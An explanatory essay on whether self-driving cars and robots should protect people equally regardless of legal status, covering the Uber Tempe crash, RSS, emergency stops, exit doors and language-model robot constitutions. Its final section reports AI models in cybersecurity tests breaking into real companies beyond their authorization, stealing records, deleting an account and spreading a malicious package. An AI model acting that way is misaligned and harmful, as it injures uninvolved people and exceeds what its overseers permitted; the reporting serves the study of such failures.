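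The software could sometimes predict that a person would cross mid-block. If it consistently classed someone as a pedestrian, it might work out their path from their speed and direction without needing a goal. Consistent classification might therefore have been enough to save Herzberg. Adding a jaywalking goal might not have saved her, because the goal would have applied to pedestrians and the software kept classing her as something else. It also kept discarding the tracking history that would have shown her moving sideways across the lanes.

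The NTSB listed the employee first among the causes. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding. The board also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of the employees in its cars, and failure to guard against the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. The further factors it listed were Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there, which methamphetamine may have affected.

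Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers like her. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its employees had reported meeting jaywalkers. The central reservation had a decorative brick path leading to the place where she crossed, although there were signs against using it. Uber used motorized dummies to train employees for encounters with jaywalkers and told its drivers to look out for people crossing mid-block, but it had not designed its software to account for them.

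The Volvo came from the factory with its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle, assuming the car's sensors worked perfectly. In 17 of them the factory system avoided her, often because the car slowed enough for her to walk clear. In the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph.

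In these simulations, the factory system began braking 1.4 seconds before the original moment of impact, only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software registered an emergency. Much of the difference in outcome therefore came from the factory system braking hard at once, whereas Uber's car would do little after recognizing the emergency.

Uber resumed testing nine months later, at up to 25 mph, with two employees in each car and Volvo's emergency braking switched on. The software now kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber also removed the one-second delay, quadrupled the limit on how quickly braking could build up, and let the car brake hard even when this would only make a collision less severe. Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through the newer software, which classed Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds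 before the original impact and began to brake more than four seconds before it, so the car would not have hit her. Because Uber had changed several things at once, the result does not show how much the new goal contributed.

### Predicting that people will break the rules

Automated vehicles should use legal status in their predictions, because the rules of the road are evidence of what people will do. Most people at a red light wait for it to change, and a car that braked for every pedestrian on the pavement would hardly move. But this evidence should not outweigh what the sensors detect.

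To use invented figures, suppose that one in 100 people who stand at the kerb mid-block are about to step out. The car then detects one of them walking steadily into the road, a movement 500 times as likely in someone who is crossing as in someone who is not. The odds that the person is crossing rise from 1 to 99 to 500 to 99, a probability of about 83 per cent. But if a programmer had assumed that nobody ever crosses there, the starting probability would be zero, and no amount of walking would change the prediction, because zero multiplied by 500 is still zero. Uber's software was less rigid, since it could use a pedestrian's observed speed, but only when it had recognized a pedestrian.

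Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, predicts what each pedestrian will do next, including when someone is likely to jaywalk, according to the public education campaign Let's Talk Self-Driving. Waymo (2026) reported 93 per cent fewer injury-causing crashes involving pedestrians over 270 million autonomous miles. This is strong evidence that its cars are safer for pedestrians, though the figure covers all pedestrians and could hide a smaller improvement for those who cross unlawfully.

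On the morning of January 23, 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside hit a nine-year-old crossing mid-block in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, according to NTSB's preliminary notice, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). Waymo said that the child had run out from behind a tall vehicle and that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before impact. flyingpenguin's *The Waymo Problem* complains that the police pointed out that the child was outside the crosswalk.

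If Waymo's account is right, the car satisfied equal response, because it braked hard for a child who had no right to be in the road. Whether 17 mph was slow enough beside parked vehicles at half past eight on a school morning is still an open question. With half a second to react and firm braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car needs about 8.6 metres to stop from 17 mph and less than four from 10 mph. Waymo would have had little reason to treat a child running into the road near a school as unlikely just because the rules forbid it.

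### Right of way is given, not taken

Once a car has predicted that someone will step in front of it, its program must determine whether to yield. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules for such decisions called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS. As Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, explain, RSS turns the legal duty of care into mathematics. It starts from five rules:

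1. Stay far enough back to avoid running into whoever is ahead.
2. Leave other drivers enough room when moving in front of them.
3. Right of way is given, not taken.
4. Take extra care where something may be hidden from view.
5. Prevent any accident you can, provided that this does not lead to a different one.

Under the third rule, a car may not drive into whoever is in the way just because it has priority. Suppose a car runs a red light and gets stuck in the middle of a junction. A second car approaches on green with plenty of room to stop. It has priority but must still brake.

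RSS applies the same rule to pedestrians. On a typical residential street, pedestrians have priority. At a crosswalk with a traffic light, priority changes with the light, so a car with a green light may drive at normal speed and assume that a person waiting on the pavement will stay there. If the person steps out anyway while the car is a safe distance away, the car must brake and let them cross.

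The safe distance comes from physics. For an obstacle that is standing still, the formula in RSS reduces to

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b

where v is the car's speed and ρ (rho) is its response time. The formula pessimistically assumes that the car accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes at b. At 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second, with a response time of half a second, acceleration of 2 metres per second squared and braking of 6, the distance is 6.7 + 0.25 + 17.3, or about 24 metres. Legal status does not appear in it. A person who steps out against the light 30 metres ahead is entitled to the same braking as one who has a green light.

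Legal status matters again when someone steps out close in front of a car. Under RSS, if a person without priority enters the road 15 metres ahead and the car hits them, the car is not responsible. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but its fifth rule still requires the car to avoid the accident if it can.

The formal RSS model requires less than its slogan suggests. It counts a manoeuvre as evasive only if it prevents the collision, so braking that would only make the collision less severe does not qualify. If no evasive manoeuvre is available, the party with priority may drive normally. In the example, firm braking would mean the car hits the person at about 20 mph instead of 30, which could well decide whether they live, but RSS, read literally, does not require it. Uber's software had the same gap in 2018, when it would not brake hard just to soften an impact. A designer who accepts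 equal response should therefore add a rule that when the car can no longer prevent a collision, it must always reduce the harm.

Limited visibility raises a similar problem. A small child may be standing behind any parked car, and a driver who always prepared for the worst would crawl down every street. RSS therefore lets a car assume that a hidden person will not rush out faster than a reasonable speed, which regulators can set for each place. The higher they set this speed, the more slowly the car has to drive. They could base it on how pedestrians ought to behave, which would treat a running child as unreasonable, or on how children near a school actually behave, which would require the car to slow down before it detects anyone. Slowing down in this way is part of equal precaution, and it makes every passenger's trip somewhat longer.

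*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) objects that RSS does not explicitly define right of way or specify when it passes from one road user to another. It suggests that, without a specific rule, most human drivers give way to whoever can reach a space faster and more easily. On that view, a pedestrian already in the lane has gained something like right of way by being there, even if the light is against them.

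Another introduction to the model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), explains that the model's proof of safety assumes other vehicles also act responsibly. The proof can therefore show that a car will not be to blame for a collision, but it does not cover someone who steps into the road drunk. That person's safety depends on the third and fifth rules. Like the old doctrine of last clear chance, these rules require whoever can still prevent the accident to do so.

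### Pedestrians who know the car will stop

If automated cars always stop for pedestrians, people may take advantage of them. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) analyses this using a model based on chicken, a game in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. At a crosswalk, the pedestrian can cross or wait, and the driver can yield or keep going. Each wants the other to give way, but a collision is the worst result for both, and much worse for the pedestrian.

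Pedestrians today usually give way even when they have priority, because the driver may be drunk or looking at a phone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that saving 20 seconds is worth 1 unit to a pedestrian and being hit is a loss of 50,000. If one human driver in 1,000 fails to stop, stepping out carries an expected loss of 50 units, so the pedestrian is better off waiting. If one driverless car in a million fails to stop, the expected loss is only 0.05 units, so the pedestrian is better off walking. Safer cars could therefore make pedestrians bolder.

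*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), a summary for planners, predicts a city in 2050 where people cross at will, children play basketball in residential streets, and the cars barely move. This prediction holds only if the car has enough distance to see the person and stop. Nobody can safely step out five metres in front of a car going 30 mph, however good its software is.

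Evidence from the streets is mixed. *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* (Ionescu, 2024) reports that in December 2024 the Washington Post journalist Geoffrey Fowler recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars in a week that did not stop for him at a marked crosswalk near his home in San Francisco. This was one person at one crosswalk, but it shows that driverless cars do not always yield, even to a pedestrian who has the right of way and is obeying the rules.

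Waymo has since made its cars drive more like people. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) describes cars that will cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck, because waiting behind it would break the rule against blocking traffic. Since Waymo accepts that its own cars can have good reasons to break a rule, it can hardly treat a pedestrian's rule-breaking as proof of recklessness.

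Pedestrians may also find it hard to tell whether a car is going to stop. In August 2026 a two-year-old fell over in a San Francisco crosswalk, and a Waymo car stopped within 13 feet of her. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Father Says Waymo Car Nearly Hit Toddler Who Fell In Noe Valley* that her father thought the car had nearly run her over, while Waymo maintained that it would not have hit her. Both may be right, since a stop about 13 feet away can look like a near miss to a parent. People who have had that experience will not step out as confidently as the pedestrians in Millard-Ball's model.

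Some people exploit the cars' caution. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco disabled a number of driverless taxis in protest by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In 2024, two men in the same city stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her telephone number while the car stayed where it was. Uber's records include two milder incidents in which pedestrians damaged its stopped test cars.

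The woman in the taxi has the best claim to a car that pushes through, because she was at risk. But her claim depends on how the men behaved towards her, and it would be just as strong if they had been standing in a crosswalk with a green light. The car could also have reversed away if the road behind was clear, called the police, or connected her with an employee. Driving into the men could be justified only if they had seriously endangered her and nothing gentler would have worked.

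Yielding can cause accidents too. In Denver in August 2026, a driver rear-ended a Waymo car that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian. *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault* (Metzger, 2026) reports that police cited the other driver for following too closely. Uber's self-driving test fleet had 37 crashes and incidents before the Tempe crash, and in 25 of them another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Uber's records do not show how many of those cars had stopped for a person. Designers should take this risk seriously, for example by having the car slow earlier and more gradually, but a dented bumper is much less serious than hitting a pedestrian.

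None of this is a reason to design cars to be less careful around jaywalkers. To win at chicken, a driver has to convince the other side that they will not swerve. A car would have to hit some of the people who step out, since pedestrians would soon see through a bluff. The company would then be injuring people to deter others, much as the owners of spring guns did. To keep traffic moving, Millard-Ball suggests fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter enforcement against jaywalkers. He also suggests the opposite approach, redesigning dense districts for people on foot and dropping passengers at the edge. A city can choose either without changing what a car does when somebody is in front of it.

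### When crossing mid-block becomes legal

Several US states and cities have recently relaxed their rules on jaywalking. Since January 2023, California's Freedom to Walk Act has barred police from stopping people for jaywalking unless a reasonably careful person would realize there was an immediate danger of a collision. New York City went further with a law that took effect in early 2025, which lets pedestrians cross at any point and against the signal, though they must still yield to traffic that has the right of way.

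Suppose a car were programmed to brake less hard for people who cross unlawfully. When New York legalized such crossings, the car would have had to start braking harder for the same people on the same streets. A car travelling at 30 mph still needed 24 metres to stop. If braking less hard for these pedestrians is wrong under the new law, it is hard to see how the old law could have justified it.

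The two laws also show that "lawful" can mean different things. In New York a person may now cross mid-block lawfully and still not have priority over cars. In California the crossing may break a traffic rule that police cannot enforce. A programmer who wanted to use legal status would have to decide which of these counts and keep the answer up to date for every city where the car drives. The car would also have to tell whether a person was inside the crosswalk or a foot outside it.

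Legalization may matter for prediction, however, because it may change what people do. If more New Yorkers begin to cross mid-block, cars there should expect it more often. The company can learn this by counting the pedestrians who do so. The count is better evidence than the statute, because people may ignore a ban for decades and may take years to notice its repeal. Before the change, a car designed to assume that New Yorkers followed the rules would have predicted their behavior very poorly.

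### Choosing whom to hit

In the cases so far, the car could avoid hitting someone by slowing down. Much of the public debate concerns a rarer case, in which the brakes have failed and the car must hit one person or another. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) asked the public what the car should do. Their website showed visitors 13 dilemmas at a time. In each, the visitor chose whether a car would stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another. The groups differed in nine ways, including number, age, sex, social status, and whether the people were crossing legally.

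The team collected almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors most strongly favoured sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Their next strongest preference was for sparing people who were crossing lawfully. Averaged over the other differences, the probability of being spared was about 35 percentage points higher for lawful pedestrians than for unlawful ones. This preference was weaker in poorer countries and countries with weaker institutions.

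This large effect probably arose because many visitors reasoned that someone who walks out against the light helped create the danger and should bear more of it. That can be a fair reason when someone must be harmed, as some theories of responsibility for risk imply. But the experiment used the colour of a traffic light to indicate responsibility, and the light is the same for an adult showing off to friends, a child chasing a ball, and someone running from an attacker. Visitors also knew for certain who would die and who was breaking the law, whereas both would be uncertain for a car in an emergency.

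The site also gave visitors no way to answer that the car should treat everyone alike, so anyone who thought so had to express a preference anyway. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) repeated the exercise with an option for equal treatment, and respondents overwhelmingly wanted cars to ignore gender, age and status. Much of the apparent preference for ranking lives therefore came from how the site posed the question.

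Their main result shows that a forced choice is a poor way to find out whether people want a distinction at all, and this applies to lawfulness as much as to wealth. It does not settle the case of jaywalkers. Nobody chooses their age, but most people choose whether to cross on red, so it would be consistent to want cars to ignore age but take account of jaywalking.

Visitors to the Moral Machine volunteered, and young, educated men were over-represented. But even a representative survey would not decide what a car should do, because a majority's preference does not cancel a person's claim not to be injured. If it did, a jaywalker would be entitled to more protection in some countries than in others, because preferences differed between countries. Majority preference would also justify killing people of lower social status, whom visitors were about as willing to sacrifice as people who crossed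 unlawfully. Few who cite the experiment in favour of lawful pedestrians would accept that.

### What the German and European experts advised

In 2017 an ethics commission appointed by Germany's transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. It forbade any distinction between people in an unavoidable accident based on personal features such as age, sex, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbade offsetting victims against one another, though it said that general programming to reduce the number of injuries might be justifiable. It thought genuine dilemmas depend too much on the particular situation for anyone to standardize the answer in advance.

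The commission did not list unlawful crossing among the personal features, but it did say that people involved in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who are not involved. On that principle, a car may not swerve onto the pavement and hit a bystander to spare somebody who ran into the road. The bystander had no part in the danger, so the same would hold if the person in the road had been crossing on green. The rule does not justify hitting a jaywalker when the car could stop. Germany included part of the commission's advice in its 2021 law on autonomous driving, which forbids weighing human lives by personal characteristics when the car cannot avoid endangering someone.

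In 2020, an expert group advising the European Commission doubted that anyone could regulate exactly what a car does in an unavoidable crash, and focused instead on how cars distribute risk during ordinary driving. For example, the room a car leaves when passing a cyclist affects the cyclist's risk long before any emergency. The group thought that a car's behaviour in a dilemma could be acceptable if it followed from a general policy of improving safety and reducing inequality between kinds of road user. It also recommended that cars adapt to pedestrians and cyclists, rather than the other way around.

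Both documents reject ranking people, but they would guide a programmer differently. The German commission mostly says what a car must not consider when it is about to hit someone. The European group asks how the car should have been driving in the minutes before, a question that comes up far more often. De Freitas, Anthony and colleagues (2020), in *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas*, argue that dilemmas about whom to hit are too contrived to guide engineering. For one to arise, a car must notice that it will certainly hit one of two people, have too little time to stop, and still have enough control to choose between them, but a car with that much control has usually had a chance to brake.

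Uber's records are a small sample, but they fit this argument. In the 37 incidents before the Tempe crash, its test cars were the striking vehicle only twice, hitting a bent post once and a parked car once. In Tempe, Uber's car also did not have to choose between Herzberg and anyone else, and in the company's later simulation it avoided her by braking.

Small decisions about risk, by contrast, occur on every journey, and a preference for people who obey the law could influence them. Suppose a car has to pass between a cyclist and a man standing unlawfully in the road. If it keeps close to the man, he faces a 5 in 10 million chance of injury and the cyclist faces 1 in 10 million. If it moves over, his chance falls to 2 in 10 million and the cyclist's rises to 3 in 10 million. Moving over is safer, with a total of 5 instead of 6. But if the programmer counts an injury to a jaywalker as half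 an injury, keeping close scores 3.5 and moving over scores 4, so the car keeps close. Over ten million such passes, the discount would cause one more injury on average, and nobody watching a single pass could tell that the car had left the man less room because he was breaking the rules.

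## Permission to give orders and permission to be present

A passenger in a driverless taxi may choose where it goes and a pedestrian may not, but the car must brake for the pedestrian whatever the passenger prefers. Most machines need to tell whose orders to follow, and badges, passwords and lists of names are reasonable ways to do this, just as a key or code limits who can switch a robot into teaching mode. These checks become a problem if a designer also uses them to decide whom the machine protects.

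Authority to command a machine and permission to be near it often belong to different people. A supervisor who runs a warehouse robot from another city may start it but may not enter its cell, because they have never taken the training. A visitor on a tour may walk past the robot but may not touch the controls. The robot should stop for either of them if they stray into the cell, and also for a burglar, who has neither kind of permission.

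Suppose the supervisor, back in the other city, sees on a camera that the visitor has wandered inside the fence, and orders the robot to finish the pallet anyway. The supervisor has full authority over the robot's work, but that does not include authority to put the visitor at risk of injury. If the visitor hits the red button beside the gate, the robot has to stop, even though the visitor has no authority over it.

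### A button that anybody can press

ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the standard for emergency stops, requires a stop that works at all times and needs only one human action. The stop must override every other function in every operating mode, without interfering with other protections such as a mechanism for releasing a trapped person. A button that worked only after a badge check would need two actions, and a cleaner without a badge couldn't use it.

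Designers must also make sure that nobody has to think through the consequences before pressing the stop button. A visitor who sees the robot arm swing towards a technician should press it, even without knowing what a stop will cost the company.

IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a company that makes emergency stop buttons, quotes the rules on where the buttons go and how they look. They must be within reach of "the operator and others who could need to actuate them", which includes people who are not on the staff list. Hand-operated buttons should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. Buttons must be red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should have no words on them, because someone who cannot read the label might hesitate.

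The company decides where to put the buttons based on its risk assessment, so it does not have to install one at the low part of the fence just because burglars land there. Precaution is therefore unequal, but a button works as well for a burglar who reaches it as for anyone else.

The rules for restarting are stricter. Releasing the button must not start the machine by itself, and the instructions must tell users to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the button before restarting it. IDEC suggests that workers in a danger zone padlock the pressed button, much as maintenance workers padlock a power switch. A company can therefore let anyone stop its robot while allowing only a few people to restart it.

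Wireless controls make it easier to get this wrong. Suppose the company replaced its buttons with a stop icon on a tablet that locks itself after a minute. Once it locked, only people who knew the password could stop the robot in a hurry. To prevent this, the standard requires at least one permanently available stop on the machine itself whenever detachable or wireless controls have emergency stops.

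An emergency stop cannot replace a guard or a scanner, because a person lying unconscious under a robot arm cannot press it. ISO therefore treats emergency stops as an additional protection.

### Doors that lock in one direction

Access control at a door usually applies to people coming in. OSHA's *Design and Construction Requirements for Exit Routes* summarizes the American rule that employees must be able to open a workplace exit door from the inside at all times "without keys, tools, or special knowledge". The door may still lock against people outside. It must not have any device or alarm that could restrict escape if it failed.

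The rule mentions only employees, but a bar that opens the door for any employee who pushes it will also open it for a burglar. *The Regulatory Reform (Fire Safety) Order 2005*, which covers England and Wales, is broader and requires that emergency doors open easily and immediately for "any person who may require to use them in an emergency".

Robot cells need similar exits. Microsoft's workplace rules for robots require that a fenced space big enough for a whole person unlock easily from the inside, with or without power. They also require steps to keep mobile robots from stopping in front of emergency exits. A robot stopped there could trap people in a fire, even if it never touches anyone.

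The American rule makes an exception for prisons and mental health facilities, which may lock exit doors from the inside, but only if supervisory staff are continuously on duty and the employer has a plan for getting occupants out in an emergency. Prisoners have no permission to leave, and the prison has good reason to enforce that. Since prisoners cannot open the doors themselves, the staff are responsible for getting them out of a fire.

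### What a lock does when the power fails

Electric locks are designed either to unlock when they lose power (fail-safe) or to stay locked (fail-secure). The Scottish Government's *Building standards* explains that electromagnetic locks, which hold a door shut with a magnet, unlock when something cuts their power, so they are fail-safe.

A fail-secure lock can work on an exit because it often controls only the outside of the door, while people inside push a bar or turn a handle that pulls back the latch mechanically.

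| Situation | Electromagnetic lock | Fail-secure lock with a push bar inside |
|---|---|---|
| Fire alarm | The alarm system cuts the power, and the door opens from both sides | People inside push the bar; people outside need a key or badge |
| Power cut | The door opens from both sides | People inside push the bar; people outside need a key |
| Danger inside, but no alarm or power cut | People inside need a sensor, release button or badge | People inside push the bar |

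In a power cut, the magnetic lock also lets thieves in, while the fail-secure lock keeps them out without trapping anyone. But in a fire, firefighters outside may need a key or tools to get through the fail-secure lock.

Fire doors limit the choice further. They have to stay latched so that a fire cannot push them open. According to iDigHardware (2023), a website about door hardware, a fail-safe electric strike (the part of the frame that holds the latch) does not meet this requirement. A fire door with an electric strike therefore needs a fail-secure one, and a handle or bar that always works from the inside.

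Under British guidance described by NSI, which inspects security companies, electric locks release when a fire alarm sounds, the power fails or someone uses an override device. The override matters because the other two triggers cover only dangers that the building's systems detect. A reader of iDigHardware, who was "terrified" on every visit to a high school, described magnetic locks on all its outside doors. The locks released for a fire alarm or a power failure, but otherwise only a few doors had a key switch or card reader on the inside. If that description is right, a pupil running from an attacker before any alarm had gone off would need a key or card to get out.

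### Pranksters and thieves

Emergency stop buttons and exits that anyone can use are as easy to abuse as a robot that halts for anybody. A prankster can press the button, and a shoplifter can leave through the emergency door with a stolen coat. A company might reasonably want to know who is pressing the button before stopping work.

Johns-Manville ran into this problem with a security door at its research building. OSHA (1981) told the company that employers may not make people press an electronic device before the panic bar works, because someone in a smoke-filled room might not find it. However, OSHA allowed a relay that alerts a security monitor when the door opens, as long as it does not slow anyone down. The company could therefore still find out about every misuse and send a guard.

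The same approach works for a robot. A camera can record who presses the stop button, and the company can place the button away from busy walkways so that people do not knock it by accident. ISO also allows a company to divide a large installation into clearly marked sections with separate stops, provided that stopping one section does not create a hazard in another. A prankster would then halt one section instead of the whole warehouse.

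Suppose pranksters press a robot arm's emergency stop button 20 times a year and each stop halts production for 15 minutes. The company loses five hours of production a year. If the button required a badge tap that took three seconds, an arm moving at only 250 millimetres per second would travel another 75 centimetres before it began to stop, and it would not stop at all for a cleaner without a badge.

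People also block exits for more ordinary reasons than theft. According to J. J. Keller's *Exit strategy* (2025), inspectors in Wisconsin found that a shop had secured its exit doors from the inside with a bicycle lock and a board. Managers said they often did this while employees were present, because the doors needed repairs to close properly.

The objection is more serious if stopping can itself hurt people. For example, a malicious stop could cut off the cooling in a chemical plant. ISO's standard calls for a stop that brings the machine to rest without creating new hazards, and it does not apply to machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. Checking badges would be a poor substitute, because an authorized worker in a panic could cause the same damage.

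A hacker on another continent is in no danger from the arm and has no need to stop it, so the company can require passwords for commands that arrive over a network and still let anyone near the arm press the red button. NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers computers that control physical equipment, recommends strict access control that does not interfere with people's interaction with the machine. It also states, "Any security measure that impairs safety is unacceptable."

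### Robots that take instructions in words

The laser scanner, the stop button and the push bar have no input for a person's status, but a robot run by a language model does, because its designers can put almost anything into the text the model receives. Typically, software gives the model a camera image, some standing rules and a task. The model returns an action in words or code, which other software turns into movement.

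Information about permission can enter this text in several ways. An owner might write, "Only Ana and Piotr may be in the stockroom after six." The owner may want the robot to report anyone else, as a security robot would, but a model could also treat the list as a guide to who is in the stockroom. The camera might pick up a sign that reads "No people beyond this point", but people may be there despite the rule. The most direct way is an order, such as "Ignore intruders and keep working." With that one sentence, the owner can get the result that the programmer in the earlier example had to change code to get.

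The first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics show why protection and obedience need different rules. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. These laws protect the burglar as much as the owner, which satisfies equal response. But they also require the robot to obey both equally, so the burglar could order it to carry the parcels to a van. A real robot should protect people regardless of their status, but it should consider their status when deciding whether to obey them.

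### Rules written by a model

In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to produce better rules than Asimov's. They call a set of such rules a constitution and put its text in front of every request to the model.

1. They took ordinary photographs of homes and offices from cameras on robots and people.
2. A model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, suggested a change that would make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child beside the robot, and an image generator made the change.
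3. Gemini invented several situations to go with the picture, with good and bad instructions for each, and wrote rules against the bad ones. One rule was "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".
4. Software combined the rules, leaving out any that repeated or conflicted with the others.
5. For some constitutions, a model then imagined a case in which a rule gave the wrong result, amended the rule to cover it, and repeated the process.

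The team also built a benchmark called ASIMOV, which compares a model's judgments with people's. The model must decide whether an instruction is undesirable in a given situation or, if the model has a constitution, whether the instruction violates it. In one example, a recycling robot is told to ignore the curious child beside it and crush the rubbish. Other questions come from hospital injury records and science fiction dilemmas.

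The researchers ran each constitution twice. In the second run, they told the model to swap its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. They did this to show how much protection the written rules would give if the model itself were compromised.

| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Agreement with people, normal run | Agreement, good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
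| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 32 generated rules, amended twice | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

The best average was 84.3 per cent, compared with 58.6 per cent for a model without rules. Most of the gap comes from the second run, in which the model without rules had only its reversed values to follow. In the normal run, the best constitution in the table added only about four percentage points. The model still disagreed with people on about one question in eight, which would be a very poor record for a safety scanner. Gemini 1.5 Pro dates from 2024, so newer models may do better.

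To learn whether a robot is as careful with a stranger as with its owner, a tester would have to ask about the child and the recycling robot twice, changing only whether the child had permission to be there. A high score would not show this, because it averages over scenarios involving chainsaws, kitchen slicers and paper-clip factories.

The rules themselves are more encouraging. One generated constitution begins with a rule to prioritize the safety of "humans and other living beings", which isn't limited to people with permission to be present. It also includes a rule to report security breaches to the appropriate authorities. A robot that followed both rules would stop for the burglar and call the police. Another constitution, generated from science fiction, prohibits following harmful orders "even when such orders come from an authority figure", which is the right response to the supervisor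 who wants the pallet finished.

But people can edit these rules, and Sermanet and colleagues want them to, since a factory may need the robot to freeze whenever somebody is near and a hospital may need it to keep working. An owner could therefore add "except intruders" to the first rule. The amending process could also introduce such an exception, because it looks for cases where a rule seems too strict. When the team applied it to Asimov's First Law, it added an exception that would let a robot perform life-saving surgery. If the model generated a case about a burglar instead of a patient, it might add a much worse one. Sermanet and colleagues advise people to review a constitution carefully before using it, but their highest-scoring one is about 300,000 characters long, or roughly 50,000 words, so a reviewer could easily miss an exception for intruders.

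They also suggest putting the constitution in a separate "safety brain" that checks commands before they reach the robot's motors. They have not built this system, but they tested the idea on seven dangerous driving commands, such as driving into a pedestrian, that an attacker had tricked a first model into producing. A second model judged each command using the camera images. It caught five without rules or extra prompting, and all seven with one of the generated constitutions. Seven commands are too few to show how reliable such a check would be. The team left out attacks on robots that received only text, because no constitution can help a model that has no trustworthy information about its surroundings. The same problem arises if an owner writes that "the man by the conveyor is a burglar" and the model cannot check it.

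### When a person overrules a refusal

A robot that can refuse orders will sometimes refuse wrongly, so somebody needs the power to overrule it. Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that this power should depend on whom the refusal protects. If a medical robot refuses a procedure because it would endanger the person giving the order, that person should be able to accept the risk and insist. But if an industrial robot refuses an order because it would endanger workers nearby, the user should not be able to insist, because they cannot consent to the risk as the user can.

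Under this proposal, a user must show authorization and accept liability to overrule the robot. This requirement determines who may overrule it, but not whether anyone may overrule a refusal that protects a third person. The reasoning is the same whether or not that person has permission to be there, because the burglar has not agreed to be hit any more than the nearby worker has.

However, the proposal by Slavkovik and colleagues has a gap, because it would let a user overrule a refusal made on ethical or legal grounds by accepting liability. Running a robot arm into an intruder is dangerous, unethical and probably illegal, so an owner might present the refusal as merely a legal matter and offer to pay any damages. The robot's designers would have to make the safety rule take precedence, because compensating someone for an injury is not the same as having their consent to cause it.

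A stricter rule could leave a robot stuck because its camera has mistaken a coat for a person. The owner needs a way to restart the robot, but it does not have to be an override. An authorized person can move the coat and confirm that the cell is empty before restarting. This corrects the robot's information about whether anyone is there and leaves the protection in place for the next person.

People without authority can also give orders that save lives. If the robot's arm has pinned a technician, a firefighter may shout at the robot to lift the arm. A robot that obeyed voice commands only from people on its list would ignore the firefighter, but one that obeyed anybody could crush the technician further if a frightened visitor shouted the wrong command. A manual release avoids this problem because the firefighter can watch the arm while moving it by hand.

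### Authority over a test

In 2026, AI models instructed to attack fictional companies in cybersecurity tests broke into real ones. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the first three cases the company found, and Anthropic later reported a fourth. Each test required a version of its model Claude to break into a target computer and find a hidden piece of information. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

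One model, Claude Opus 4.7, could not find the information on its assigned target. It searched more widely and found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional target. It downloaded user records and deleted an account before losing access. In September, Anthropic published an assessment based on the model's written reasoning and further experiments. In its reasoning, the model described the website and its 433 users as real. When researchers questioned it at different points in the attack, it answered 89 per cent of the time that the company was real and 75 per cent of the time that it had authorization to access the system. It had inferred the authorization from the similar name and from being able to reach the site. When asked who had granted the authorization and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that the authorization did not.

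Anthropic then replayed the attack with small changes to what the model received.

| Added information | How often the model acted against the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| A banner on the system stating that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A note in the instructions prohibiting access | 0% |

More evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, which is unsurprising because the model had already described it as real. Evidence about authorization made a large difference, and after the banner appeared, most of the remaining activity was reading pages or data. The model had treated its authority over the exercise as settling who the exercise could affect. But the 433 users had never joined the exercise, and nobody who could speak for them had agreed to it.

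In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. In September it withdrew that interpretation, concluding that the models had also been reckless and had read the evidence in ways that favoured continuing. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. When researchers made it clearer that the environment was real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, newer models took a severely harmful action about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5.

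In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but the command for doing so did not work. It tried eight times in all, and along the way it broke into a stranger's computer.

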